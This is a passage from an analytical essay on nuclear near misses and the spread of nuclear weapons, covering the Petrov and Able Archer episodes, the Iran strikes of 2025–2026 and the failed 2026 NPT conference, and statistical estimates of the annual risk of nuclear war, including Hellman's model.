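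Declassified documents, which are more reliable than this anecdote, show that the alarms had real effects. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some bomber crews started their engines when the same fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. But this time officers dealt with the alarm without calling a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious. He also warned the president to expect another false alert but thought "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

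The documents therefore strengthen the claim that computer faults could set American nuclear forces in motion, but they do not show that anyone considered launching. Even on the night of Brzezinski's call, separate sensors contradicted the alarm, and the president had not yet heard of it. These incidents do not meet the test, though the margin in June 1980 may have been only a few minutes.

### Stanislav Petrov's alarm

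Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the control center, doubted it. Soviet doctrine led him to expect a first strike with far more than five missiles, and the system could not pick out the missiles' exhaust trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right. Petrov later suggested that sunlight reflecting off the Earth had triggered the warning.

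Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the popular version of the Petrov incident, in which it nearly led to nuclear war. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Petrov chose not to notify his superiors, who would have alerted the political leadership.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). He accepts Petrov's account of his actions and thinks Petrov deserves praise for them. But the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors and could only tell them he thought it was false. At least three higher command centers would then have assessed it, ending with the General Staff.

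Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. It had built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Even the faster option it was developing in the 1980s required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before a launch. If every command center had believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command readying the forces to retaliate.

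Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, took the opposite view. Akarinohon's *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that leaders who were told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's case is stronger on what the Soviet system was meant to do, because it rests on how the forces worked. Blair was predicting how frightened people would act, which no document can refute. But his prediction assumes that the leaders already believed in the attack, and several groups of officers would have had to make the same mistake before they did.

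Petrov's alarm fails the test by a wide margin. He could not fire anything, many barriers remained, and there is no evidence that anyone considered a launch. Podvig's research has weakened the claim that Petrov saved the world, but it has not made the warning system look any better, since false alarms were common. According to a semi-official Russian history that Podvig mentions, the defense minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer about this alarm.

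### Able Archer

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack, and their intelligence services were running a large operation, RYAN, to look for signs of one. They thought NATO might use an exercise as cover. In a related exercise shortly before, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

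In Chatham House's account of the exercise, Moscow told its spies in London to watch for alerts at Western bases, then wrongly informed them that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their readiness and suspended combat flights. The chief of the General Staff may have moved to a wartime bunker. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in the hospital throughout. The alarm faded when the exercise ended.

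The dispute is about what Soviet leaders believed. Andrian Danilevich, a general who worked at the General Staff, said there was never a war scare there and that nobody expected an immediate attack. A 1984 American intelligence estimate also concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. But British defense intelligence thought the Soviet response to the exercise was unprecedented. A 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisory board, released in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without realizing it.

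That review strengthens the evidence that Soviet forces took unusual precautions, but it does not show that anyone planned to strike first. No public record from the Politburo or the General Staff shows leaders discussing a launch. Able Archer fails the test on present evidence, though this judgment is less certain than the one about the Petrov incident because the records that could change it are still closed.

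### The Norwegian rocket and the Indian missile

On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had written to Russia and other neighbors a month earlier, giving the launch site, the expected landing areas and a range of possible dates. The warning apparently never reached the Russian radar crews, and the rocket looked to them like an American missile launched from a submarine. A single missile was an unlikely way to start a war, but Russian officers feared it might be meant to blind their radars before a larger attack.

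Within minutes, an aide brought President Boris Yeltsin one of the briefcases used to authorize a nuclear launch. Yeltsin spoke by phone with the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, while they followed the rocket's path. After several minutes it was clear that the rocket would land outside Russia. Chatham House calls this a case of mistaken identity in which the warning system worked properly.

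No other false alarm in these surveys so clearly reached a leader with the means to order a launch in front of him. But the incident fails the test because there is no good evidence that Yeltsin or anyone else considered firing. The accounts of his few minutes of deliberation come from a handful of Russian officials and later writers. The radars were also still tracking the rocket, and each minute of tracking made the alarm less plausible.

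On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody when it came down near Mian Channu, in Punjab. India took two days to acknowledge the accident, which it first blamed on a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

Unlike the Norwegian rocket, this was a weapon, and it landed in the territory of a nuclear-armed rival that had received no notice. But it was a single missile during a quiet period, and Pakistan protested through diplomats. A nuclear response would have required several more decisions, and no public evidence shows that Pakistani leaders considered a nuclear response. Both governments have said little about what their commanders thought while the missile was in the air, so this grade could also change.

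### Goldsboro and other accidents

The two hydrogen bombs that fell near Goldsboro in 1961 posed a different danger, an accidental explosion. One broke apart on landing because its parachute failed, and only the last safety switch kept the other from exploding. Two years later, Robert McNamara said the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross".

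Goldsboro came closer to an explosion than any of the false alarms did. But an accidental explosion would have led to nuclear war only if American leaders had mistaken it for a Soviet attack and retaliated. The Air Force knew that one of its own bombers had been in trouble over North Carolina, which would have made that mistake less likely.

In 1980 a Titan II missile blew up in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, after a maintenance worker dropped a heavy socket that punctured a fuel tank. The blast killed an airman and threw the warhead about 200 yards. A nuclear explosion would have been a national disaster, but the crew had known for hours that the missile was leaking fuel, so they would not have mistaken it for a Soviet strike. A nuclear explosion in the 1968 bomber crash near the Thule warning radar would have been much easier to mistake for an attack.

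### What the graded cases support

| Incident | Someone able to fire? | What stood in the way | Did anyone consider firing? | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Yes, the captain | Two other officers | Probably | Conflicting, mostly secondhand |
| Stray U-2, 1962 | Yes, two fighter pilots | The pilots' discipline | No sign of it | Good |
| U-2 shot down, 1962 | Yes, Kennedy | Several further steps | Only conventional bombing | Good |
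| Battlefield weapons in Cuba, 1962 | Yes, Soviet forces | Kennedy's decision not to invade | No sign of it | Good on the weapons, weak on plans |
| Training data, 1979 | Unclear | Separate radars, the president | No sign of it | Good |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Almost, a minute from Carter | Separate sensors, the president | No sign of it | Good on the alert, secondhand on the call |
| Petrov, 1983 | Not Petrov himself | At least three command centers, then the leadership | No sign of it | Good on Petrov's actions |
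| Able Archer, 1983 | Unclear | A decision to strike first | No sign of it | Poor at the top level |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yes, Yeltsin | Continued radar tracking | No sign of it | Thin |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Unclear | Several decisions in Pakistan | No sign of it | Official statements only |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Does not apply | One switch, then a mistaken retaliation | No | Good on the accident |

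Ten of these eleven cases were possible paths to war, but only B-59 passes the test. Bordne's story would be a second if someone could confirm it. The result supports Tertrais on most of the famous alarms, which ended while several barriers were still in place, and Chatham House on the worst case, because the last barriers on B-59 were two men in an overheated submarine whom nobody in Moscow or Washington could have helped.

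False alarms usually ended because a separate source of information contradicted them. In 1979 and 1980 the other sensors showed nothing, and in 1995 the rocket flew in the wrong direction for an attack. People still had to decide, with little time, to trust the contradicting information. In the Cuban cases, the outcome depended on Kennedy's refusal to bomb or invade and on colleagues who calmed an exhausted captain, so better sensors would not have been enough.

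The count is low partly because the test is strict about intent, which is rarely recorded. The count also covers mainly the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia. Chatham House found no reported incident of this kind in China, but warned against treating secrecy as a sign of safety.

Accidents with single weapons, such as the near-explosion at Goldsboro, should be counted separately from narrow escapes from war, such as B-59. In Baum and colleagues' model, an accidental explosion leads to war only if a government mistakes it for an attack and retaliates. They found no case in which a weapon had come close to exploding by accident on foreign soil, where that mistake would be easiest to make. The two kinds of incident also need different remedies. A better safety switch would have reduced the danger at Goldsboro but not on B-59, where the danger was that the captain would fire a working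 torpedo on purpose.

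## Why nine states have nuclear weapons and not dozens

Nearly all the best-documented near misses involved the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia. More nuclear-armed states would have meant more warning systems that could fail and more crises that could escalate. In the early 1960s, officials expected many more states to acquire nuclear weapons.

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that without one there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963). There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which had probably built its first weapons by 1967. India's test in 1974 made seven, and there are nine now.

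That does not prove Kennedy wrong, because he was describing what might happen if the test ban talks failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that summer, but it allowed underground tests, so it did little to stop a determined country. India's 1974 test was underground. Warnings like Kennedy's may have mattered more than the treaty. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), suggests that some fears about the spread of the bomb were self-defeating prophecies, because they led governments to act.

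### Where countries dropped out

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) traced every known national effort to develop nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. It found that 31 countries had at least explored a weapons program, 17 had launched one (16 according to another summary of the paper), and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa.

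Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) uses Bleek's data and defines the stages. A country is considering nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether to seek them, or build up relevant skills without a dedicated program. It is pursuing them if it has an active program to acquire them or to be able to build them at short notice. It possesses them once it has a device it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one.

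More than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons in the late 1970s. By Our World in Data's count, only Syria has considered them in recent years and only Iran has pursued them. North Korea is the only country to have acquired them since the Cold War ended.

If all 31 countries had built nuclear weapons, the world would have had more nuclear powers than Kennedy feared. Of the 21 that did not, 14 never started a program and seven started one but did not finish. Most of the 21 therefore went without the bomb because they decided not to start. Some governments may have decided this because they expected to fail or to be punished, so these figures alone cannot distinguish a lack of interest from a fear of the consequences.

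A lack of technical ability does not seem to have been the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons. From 1939 to 2012, 31 countries, not all of them on Bleek's list, developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs, but only ten of those built an arsenal.

### How countries stopped

**Alliance pressure.** Taiwan began a secret weapons program after China's first test. It bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type that supplied India's plutonium. In the 1970s American pressure stopped Taiwan's work on extracting plutonium and kept South Korea from buying a French extraction plant. Taiwan later resumed the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official in the program who was informing for the CIA, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down the reactor. Taiwan gave in because it depended on American arms and support, but the United States had to intervene twice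 and needed an informant inside the program.

Sweden is a standard example of a state that decided against nuclear weapons for domestic reasons. Its military leaders wanted them in the 1950s, and its scientists worked on a bomb design. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. The government restricted the work to research on protection against nuclear attack, a category broad enough that some design work continued. By the mid-1960s many officers thought a bomb would take too much money from conventional forces. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The United States also influenced the decision, both through persuasion and because Swedish planners expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked.

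**Mutual inspection.** Argentina and Brazil each developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards, under military governments that distrusted each other. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's nuclear plants. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the air force had dug for a nuclear test. The following year the two countries founded a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. They also accepted IAEA safeguards, and both later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No stronger state imposed the arrangement, but Argentina and Brazil had not fought a war with each other since the 1850s, so they had less hostility to overcome than India and Pakistan would.

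South Africa is the only country to have dismantled a nuclear arsenal it built itself. It had built six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ended the program soon after taking office in 1989. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the weapons only in 1993, after destroying them. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Soviet power was fading, which removed the main threat the bombs were meant to deter. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation. Some historians suspect his government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black majority government.

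**Inherited weapons.** When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, and Kazakhstan and Belarus also had large numbers. Our World in Data does not count the three as nuclear powers because they never had operational control of the weapons. Ukraine could perhaps have gained control eventually, but only at great cost and against the wishes of Washington and Moscow. It agreed to give up the weapons in return for money, reactor fuel and the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and 2022. It is uncertain whether keeping the weapons would have prevented the invasion, but other governments now have a reason to distrust such promises.

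Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003 under a mix of coercion and bargaining. It had been under sanctions for years when it opened secret talks with Britain and the United States earlier that year. In October the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya stopped and searched. After Muammar Qaddafi gave up the program, Washington lifted most of its sanctions. The invasion of Iraq in the spring of 2003 may have frightened him, although he had been looking for a way out of isolation since the 1990s. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

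### The four that got through

Four states have nuclear weapons today besides the five that the treaty recognizes. Israel got its reactor at Dimona from France. American inspectors visited it in the 1960s, but the Israelis hid the underground plant that extracted plutonium. India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes.

Pakistan relied heavily on theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. Urenco enriched uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Khan took home designs for them and lists of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from European firms. Starting in the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and gave Libya plans for a warhead. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's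 president pardoned him.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When the IAEA began inspections in 1992, it found signs that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. A deal that year froze the reactor in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty the next year.

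All four had a dangerous enemy and no protector they fully trusted. The great powers that might have stopped them also had other priorities. The United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, for example, and China feared North Korea's collapse more than its bomb.

### Testing the explanations

*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) explains these cases in terms of security. In its theory, a state wants the bomb only if it faces a serious threat that its own forces and its allies cannot handle. To build one, it must also be strong enough to discourage an attack on its program or have a powerful ally to shield it. Weak states without protectors rarely succeed, because their enemies can stop them first. Protected states usually have less need for a bomb, and an ally can threaten to abandon them if they try to build one.

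The theory fits Taiwan, Iraq and North Korea well. A weakness is that historians have to judge how serious each threat was, and they may judge it more serious if they already know the country built a bomb.

Way and Weeks (2012) argue that personalist regimes, in which one ruler dominates the state, have stronger motives to seek nuclear weapons and face fewer constraints. A bomb may protect such a ruler from foreign intervention, and there is no independent party or parliament to stop him. Iraq under Saddam Hussein, Libya under Qaddafi and North Korea all fit this description.

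Jacques Hymans argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers like these may also be bad at running nuclear programs. A bomb program needs scientists and engineers who can plan for years and report failures honestly. Rulers who bully them, set impossible deadlines or reward loyalty over competence slow the work. By Hymans's count, all seven programs launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since 1970, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average.

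If success had been equally likely in both periods, there would have been less than a 1 percent chance of all the unsuccessful programs falling in the later one. So something almost certainly changed, but bad management is only one possible explanation. The later programs also faced the treaty, export controls, closer surveillance and, in a few cases, bombing. Some of the governments gave up under pressure before anyone could tell whether their scientists would have succeeded.

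In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that the threat of sanctions keeps countries with much to lose from seeking nuclear weapons. Sanctions have a poor record against countries already building a bomb, such as Pakistan and North Korea, but Miller considered this record misleading because only the stubborn or self-sufficient are left to punish. In 1976 and 1977, Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in sensitive nuclear technology. Miller found that countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start weapons programs after those laws than before. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in those years, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the laws.

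Scholars also disagree about whether civilian nuclear technology contributes to the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed.

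Miller argues that a nuclear energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Foreign suppliers, visible reactors and safeguards give intelligence agencies more to watch. A country that depends on imported reactors and fuel also loses more if its suppliers cut it off.

Both findings could be correct, because Fuhrmann counts agreements of every kind, including those for research reactors, while Miller counts only programs to generate electricity. India and Taiwan used research reactors for their plutonium, and a country can buy such a reactor without depending on foreign fuel for its electricity.

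### Bombing nuclear programs

States have sometimes used force when other tools failed. In a cross-national study, Robison and colleagues found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons and drops sharply once it has them. A government that starts a program therefore has good reason to hide it and finish quickly.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was about to begin operating. The raid delayed Iraq's efforts to make plutonium for a bomb. But the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, found that Saddam Hussein responded by setting up a larger, secret weapons program based on enriched uranium. Foreign governments did not learn how large it was until after the 1991 Gulf War. Ending the program took that war and years of work by UN inspectors, who had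 unusually broad powers to dismantle it.

Israel's attack on Syria was more successful. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria had secretly built in the desert with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. There is no sign that Syria tried again before civil war broke out in 2011. The program apparently depended on this one building, and because Israel said nothing in public, Syria's president could ignore the attack without losing face.

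### Iran since June 2025

Iran had a much larger program, spread over many sites. Iran has long insisted the program is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it included organized work on weapons until 2003. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

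Murphy reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants. But Iran's already enriched uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent when the attacks began. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, which takes little further work to reach from 60 percent. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile could be enough for ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors should check such material every month but have not been able to verify it since the bombing.

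In September 2025 Iran agreed to new inspection procedures, then canceled the agreement in November after the IAEA's board demanded information about the stockpile. However, WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported in February 2026 that Iran had let inspectors into facilities that had not been bombed.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit mainly military targets. The IAEA also recorded damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant, to a heavy water plant, and to a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr power reactor. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Reuters (2026) found that the agency's early June reports differed very little from those it issued just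 before this second war.

A memorandum ended the war in June 2026. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi then expected inspections to go ahead. But since the February attacks, his inspectors have apparently entered only Bushehr, which the 2025 bombing did not hit.

The agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency fears Iran is moving some of that uranium to the new plant. Iran has told the agency that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites.

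In late November President Trump threatened new strikes on Iran in 2027 if nuclear talks failed (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*). On 1 December he said Washington was no longer seeking an agreement (CGTN, *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran deal amid Middle East tensions*, 2026). An American naval blockade of Iran continues.

The strikes probably delayed Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale, and no public evidence shows that it has built a weapon. But before June 2025 the IAEA knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where most of it was, and now it knows neither. The strikes also gave Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a deterrent. Nobody outside Iran can yet judge whether the strikes reduced the chance of an Iranian bomb, because that depends on the missing uranium and on what those leaders decide.

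### The failed review conference of 2026

The attacks also divided the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the final draft said Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on this language. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to the members.

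It was the third review conference in a row to fail. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames all three failures on regional disputes, which he thinks should not be the focus of these meetings. The treaty stays in force whether or not members agree on a final document, and members at the 2026 conference still expressed general support for it. The failures are therefore weak evidence that more countries will seek the bomb, but better evidence that members can no longer act together when a great power or its partner is party to the dispute.

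### What the low number shows

Lack of demand probably explains most of why so few states have nuclear weapons. About 160 countries are not known to have ever explored them, and most of those that did never launched a program. This is the most reassuring explanation for a decentralized order, because nobody has to restrain a country that does not want the bomb. But demand can change. Germany, Japan and South Korea could probably build nuclear weapons and rely on American protection instead. They might reconsider if they stopped trusting that protection, so some of the apparent lack of demand depends on having a protector.

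Technical difficulty has delayed nuclear programs most in countries with weak institutions, such as Libya and Iraq. This protection does not last if the technology keeps getting easier to obtain. Pakistan and North Korea were poor, but they persisted and built nuclear weapons. Centrifuge plants are easier to hide than reactors, which makes a secret program harder to find and bomb.

Good management clearly helped keep Taiwan and South Korea from getting nuclear weapons, and Miller's work on sanctions suggests that it also discouraged other countries from ever starting weapons programs. In most of these cases, though, a much stronger state was pressing a weaker one that depended on it, and equals could not easily do that to each other. Argentina and Brazil are the best evidence that equals can restrain themselves, but they are only one pair of rivals, and they had little to fight about.

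Successes in preventing proliferation are also easier to reverse than failures. A country that stops its weapons program can restart it later, while only South Africa has dismantled nuclear weapons it built. As a result, nine is the highest number of nuclear states the world has had, though it is far below the old forecasts. Even slow proliferation will keep raising that number unless more countries give up their arsenals.

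## What the record implies about the chance of nuclear war per year and per century

Whether nine nuclear-armed states are too many depends on how likely they are to fight a nuclear war. That chance is hard to estimate because there has been no nuclear war since August 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second state with the bomb. The years without one put an upper limit on the annual chance. To narrow the estimate further, analysts have to add evidence from near misses or ask people for forecasts.

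Published estimates also differ in whether they cover any nuclear war or only a full-scale one. The chance of any nuclear war could be several times the chance of a full-scale one. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer known mainly for his work on cryptography, has published several of the best-known estimates. His *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for convenience.

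### What 77 years of peace can rule out

If the annual hazard is *p* and never changes, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war is (1 − *p*)^77.

| Annual hazard | Chance of 77 years of peace | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.3 percent | 79 percent | 26 percent |
| 1 percent | 46 percent | 63 percent |
| 3 percent | 10 percent | 95 percent |
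| 10 percent | 0.03 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 all but rules out an annual chance of 10 percent, but so long a peace would be only twice as likely if the annual chance were 0.1 percent as if it were 1 percent.

Statisticians often set an upper bound at the annual hazard *p* that would have given 77 years without nuclear war only a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^77 = 0.05 gives 3.8 percent a year, and a common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.9 percent. This is a bound with 95 percent confidence, which does not mean that the true hazard has a 95 percent chance of being lower. The record cannot set a lower bound above zero, because a hazard of zero would also have produced no nuclear war. The same upper bound applies to full-scale nuclear war, which cannot be more likely than nuclear war of any size.

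The bound depends on where the count begins. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) counts only the 37 years after 1975, by which time the warning systems it studies had taken shape, and gets a bound of 8 percent a year. Starting in 1945 includes the attacks on Japan, which gives a rate of one nuclear war in 81 years, or 1.2 percent a year. Luisa Rodriguez of the research group Rethink Priorities (2019) did a similar calculation but put little trust in it, because in 1945 nobody could retaliate against the United States.

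Some political scientists have tried to get more data by counting pairs of countries instead of years. Robert Rauchhaus concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8.5 million times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both countries had them. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, a paper for the US Air War College, rejects this result because many of the pairs had no plausible reason to fight and the method breaks down when the data contain no case of the event. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller handled the problem better, but their estimates were too uncertain to settle how much nuclear weapons deter war. Steward finds the record consistent with an average of one nuclear war per century between nuclear-armed rivals.

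### Why the starting assumption matters

To forecast from the record, an analyst needs a prior, which is a judgment of how plausible each possible annual chance of war was before the evidence came in. Bayes's theorem then gives more weight to the lower chances, because they made the peace more likely. The choice of prior makes a large difference to the forecast when the only evidence is an unbroken run of peace.

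Under a uniform prior, every annual hazard from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. After *n* years without nuclear war, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For 77 years without one and a century ahead, that is 100/178, or 56 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to hazards near 0 and near 100 percent, and the result is about 34 percent. Statisticians like this prior because the answer is the same whether they express the risk as a probability or as odds. A prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold range of annual hazard between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 yields about 19 percent.

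The uniform prior is hard to defend. Applied in 1949, it would have put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 91 percent, close to C. P. Snow's mistaken certainty in 1960. The Jeffreys prior has the same fault to a lesser degree, since it would have put the chance of 77 years of peace at only 6 percent. A prior that favors small hazards seems more reasonable, but its range is a matter of judgment, and extending it down to 1 in a million would lower the forecast further.

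These forecasts also show that when the hazard itself is uncertain, multiplying an annual figure by 100, or compounding it, gives the wrong chance for a century. The uniform prior implies a 1.3 percent chance of nuclear war next year and a 56 percent chance over a century. Compounding the annual figure would give 72 percent, which is too high for this prior because each further year of peace would be a reason to reduce the estimate.

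### Hellman's chain of failures

Hellman tries to learn more from the peaceful years by looking at what happened during them. He compares each year to the toss of a coin that has always come up tails. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, that is evidence about how it is weighted, even though it still landed tails.

His model for this reasoning is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until one crashed in July 2000. A tire burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before then, Concorde tires had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. An analyst who had studied these partial failures might have seen the danger before the crash.

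In 2008 Hellman applied the method to nuclear war, considering only crises over Cuba. Blackman (2009), in *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, sets out the three numbers he multiplied:

- **Events that could start a crisis: 6 percent a year.** Hellman counted three in about 50 years. They were the American missiles placed in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and plans for missile defenses in Eastern Europe.
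- **Chance that such an event leads to a major crisis: 33 percent.** Only the missiles in Turkey had done so.
- **Chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in such a crisis: 10 to 50 percent.** Hellman based this on the history of the missile crisis and on what participants said about it.

The product is a 0.2 to 1 percent chance per year that a nuclear weapon is used. In his own summary, Hellman gives a lower range, 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, because he is estimating the chance of full-scale war. The two ranges match if the first use of a weapon has a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to full-scale war. Even 0.02 percent a year is at least 200 times the rate of catastrophic failure he cites for a modern nuclear power plant.

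The first two steps of the chain rest on a single event, the Cuban missile crisis. Multiplying 6 percent by 33 percent gives 2 percent a year, or one major crisis in 50 years. One event in 50 years is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 9 a year. The last step, the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use, depends on whose view of 1962 one accepts. Replacing Hellman's 10 to 50 percent with McGeorge Bundy's 1 in 100 lowers the chance of nuclear use to 0.02 percent a year.

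Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war, such as Berlin, Korea or a false alarm. It is a lower bound only if his figures for the Cuban route are not too high.

Hellman later preferred a simpler argument. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he tested annual probabilities of full-scale war that differ by a factor of ten. At 10 percent a year, the chance of surviving 60 years of mutual deterrence would have been less than 1 in 500, so 10 percent is almost surely too high. At 0.1 percent a year, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years on average before a full-scale war, which he thinks is too optimistic. That leaves about 1 percent, which he takes to mean anything from 0.3 to 3 percent.

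An annual risk of 10 percent is too high to fit the record, but the argument that 0.1 percent is too low rests on intuition. Hellman says he informally polled about 1,000 people and that the vast majority shared both judgments. Their agreement that 0.1 percent is too low is weak evidence, because people have no experience of systems that go 1,000 years between disasters. The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence. If it had a 10 percent chance of ending in full-scale war, that month alone would bring the average risk since 1949 to about 0.13 percent a year. Hellman also argues that even 0.1 percent a year would be unacceptable, since it adds up to nearly 10 percent over a century.

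### A model of false alarms

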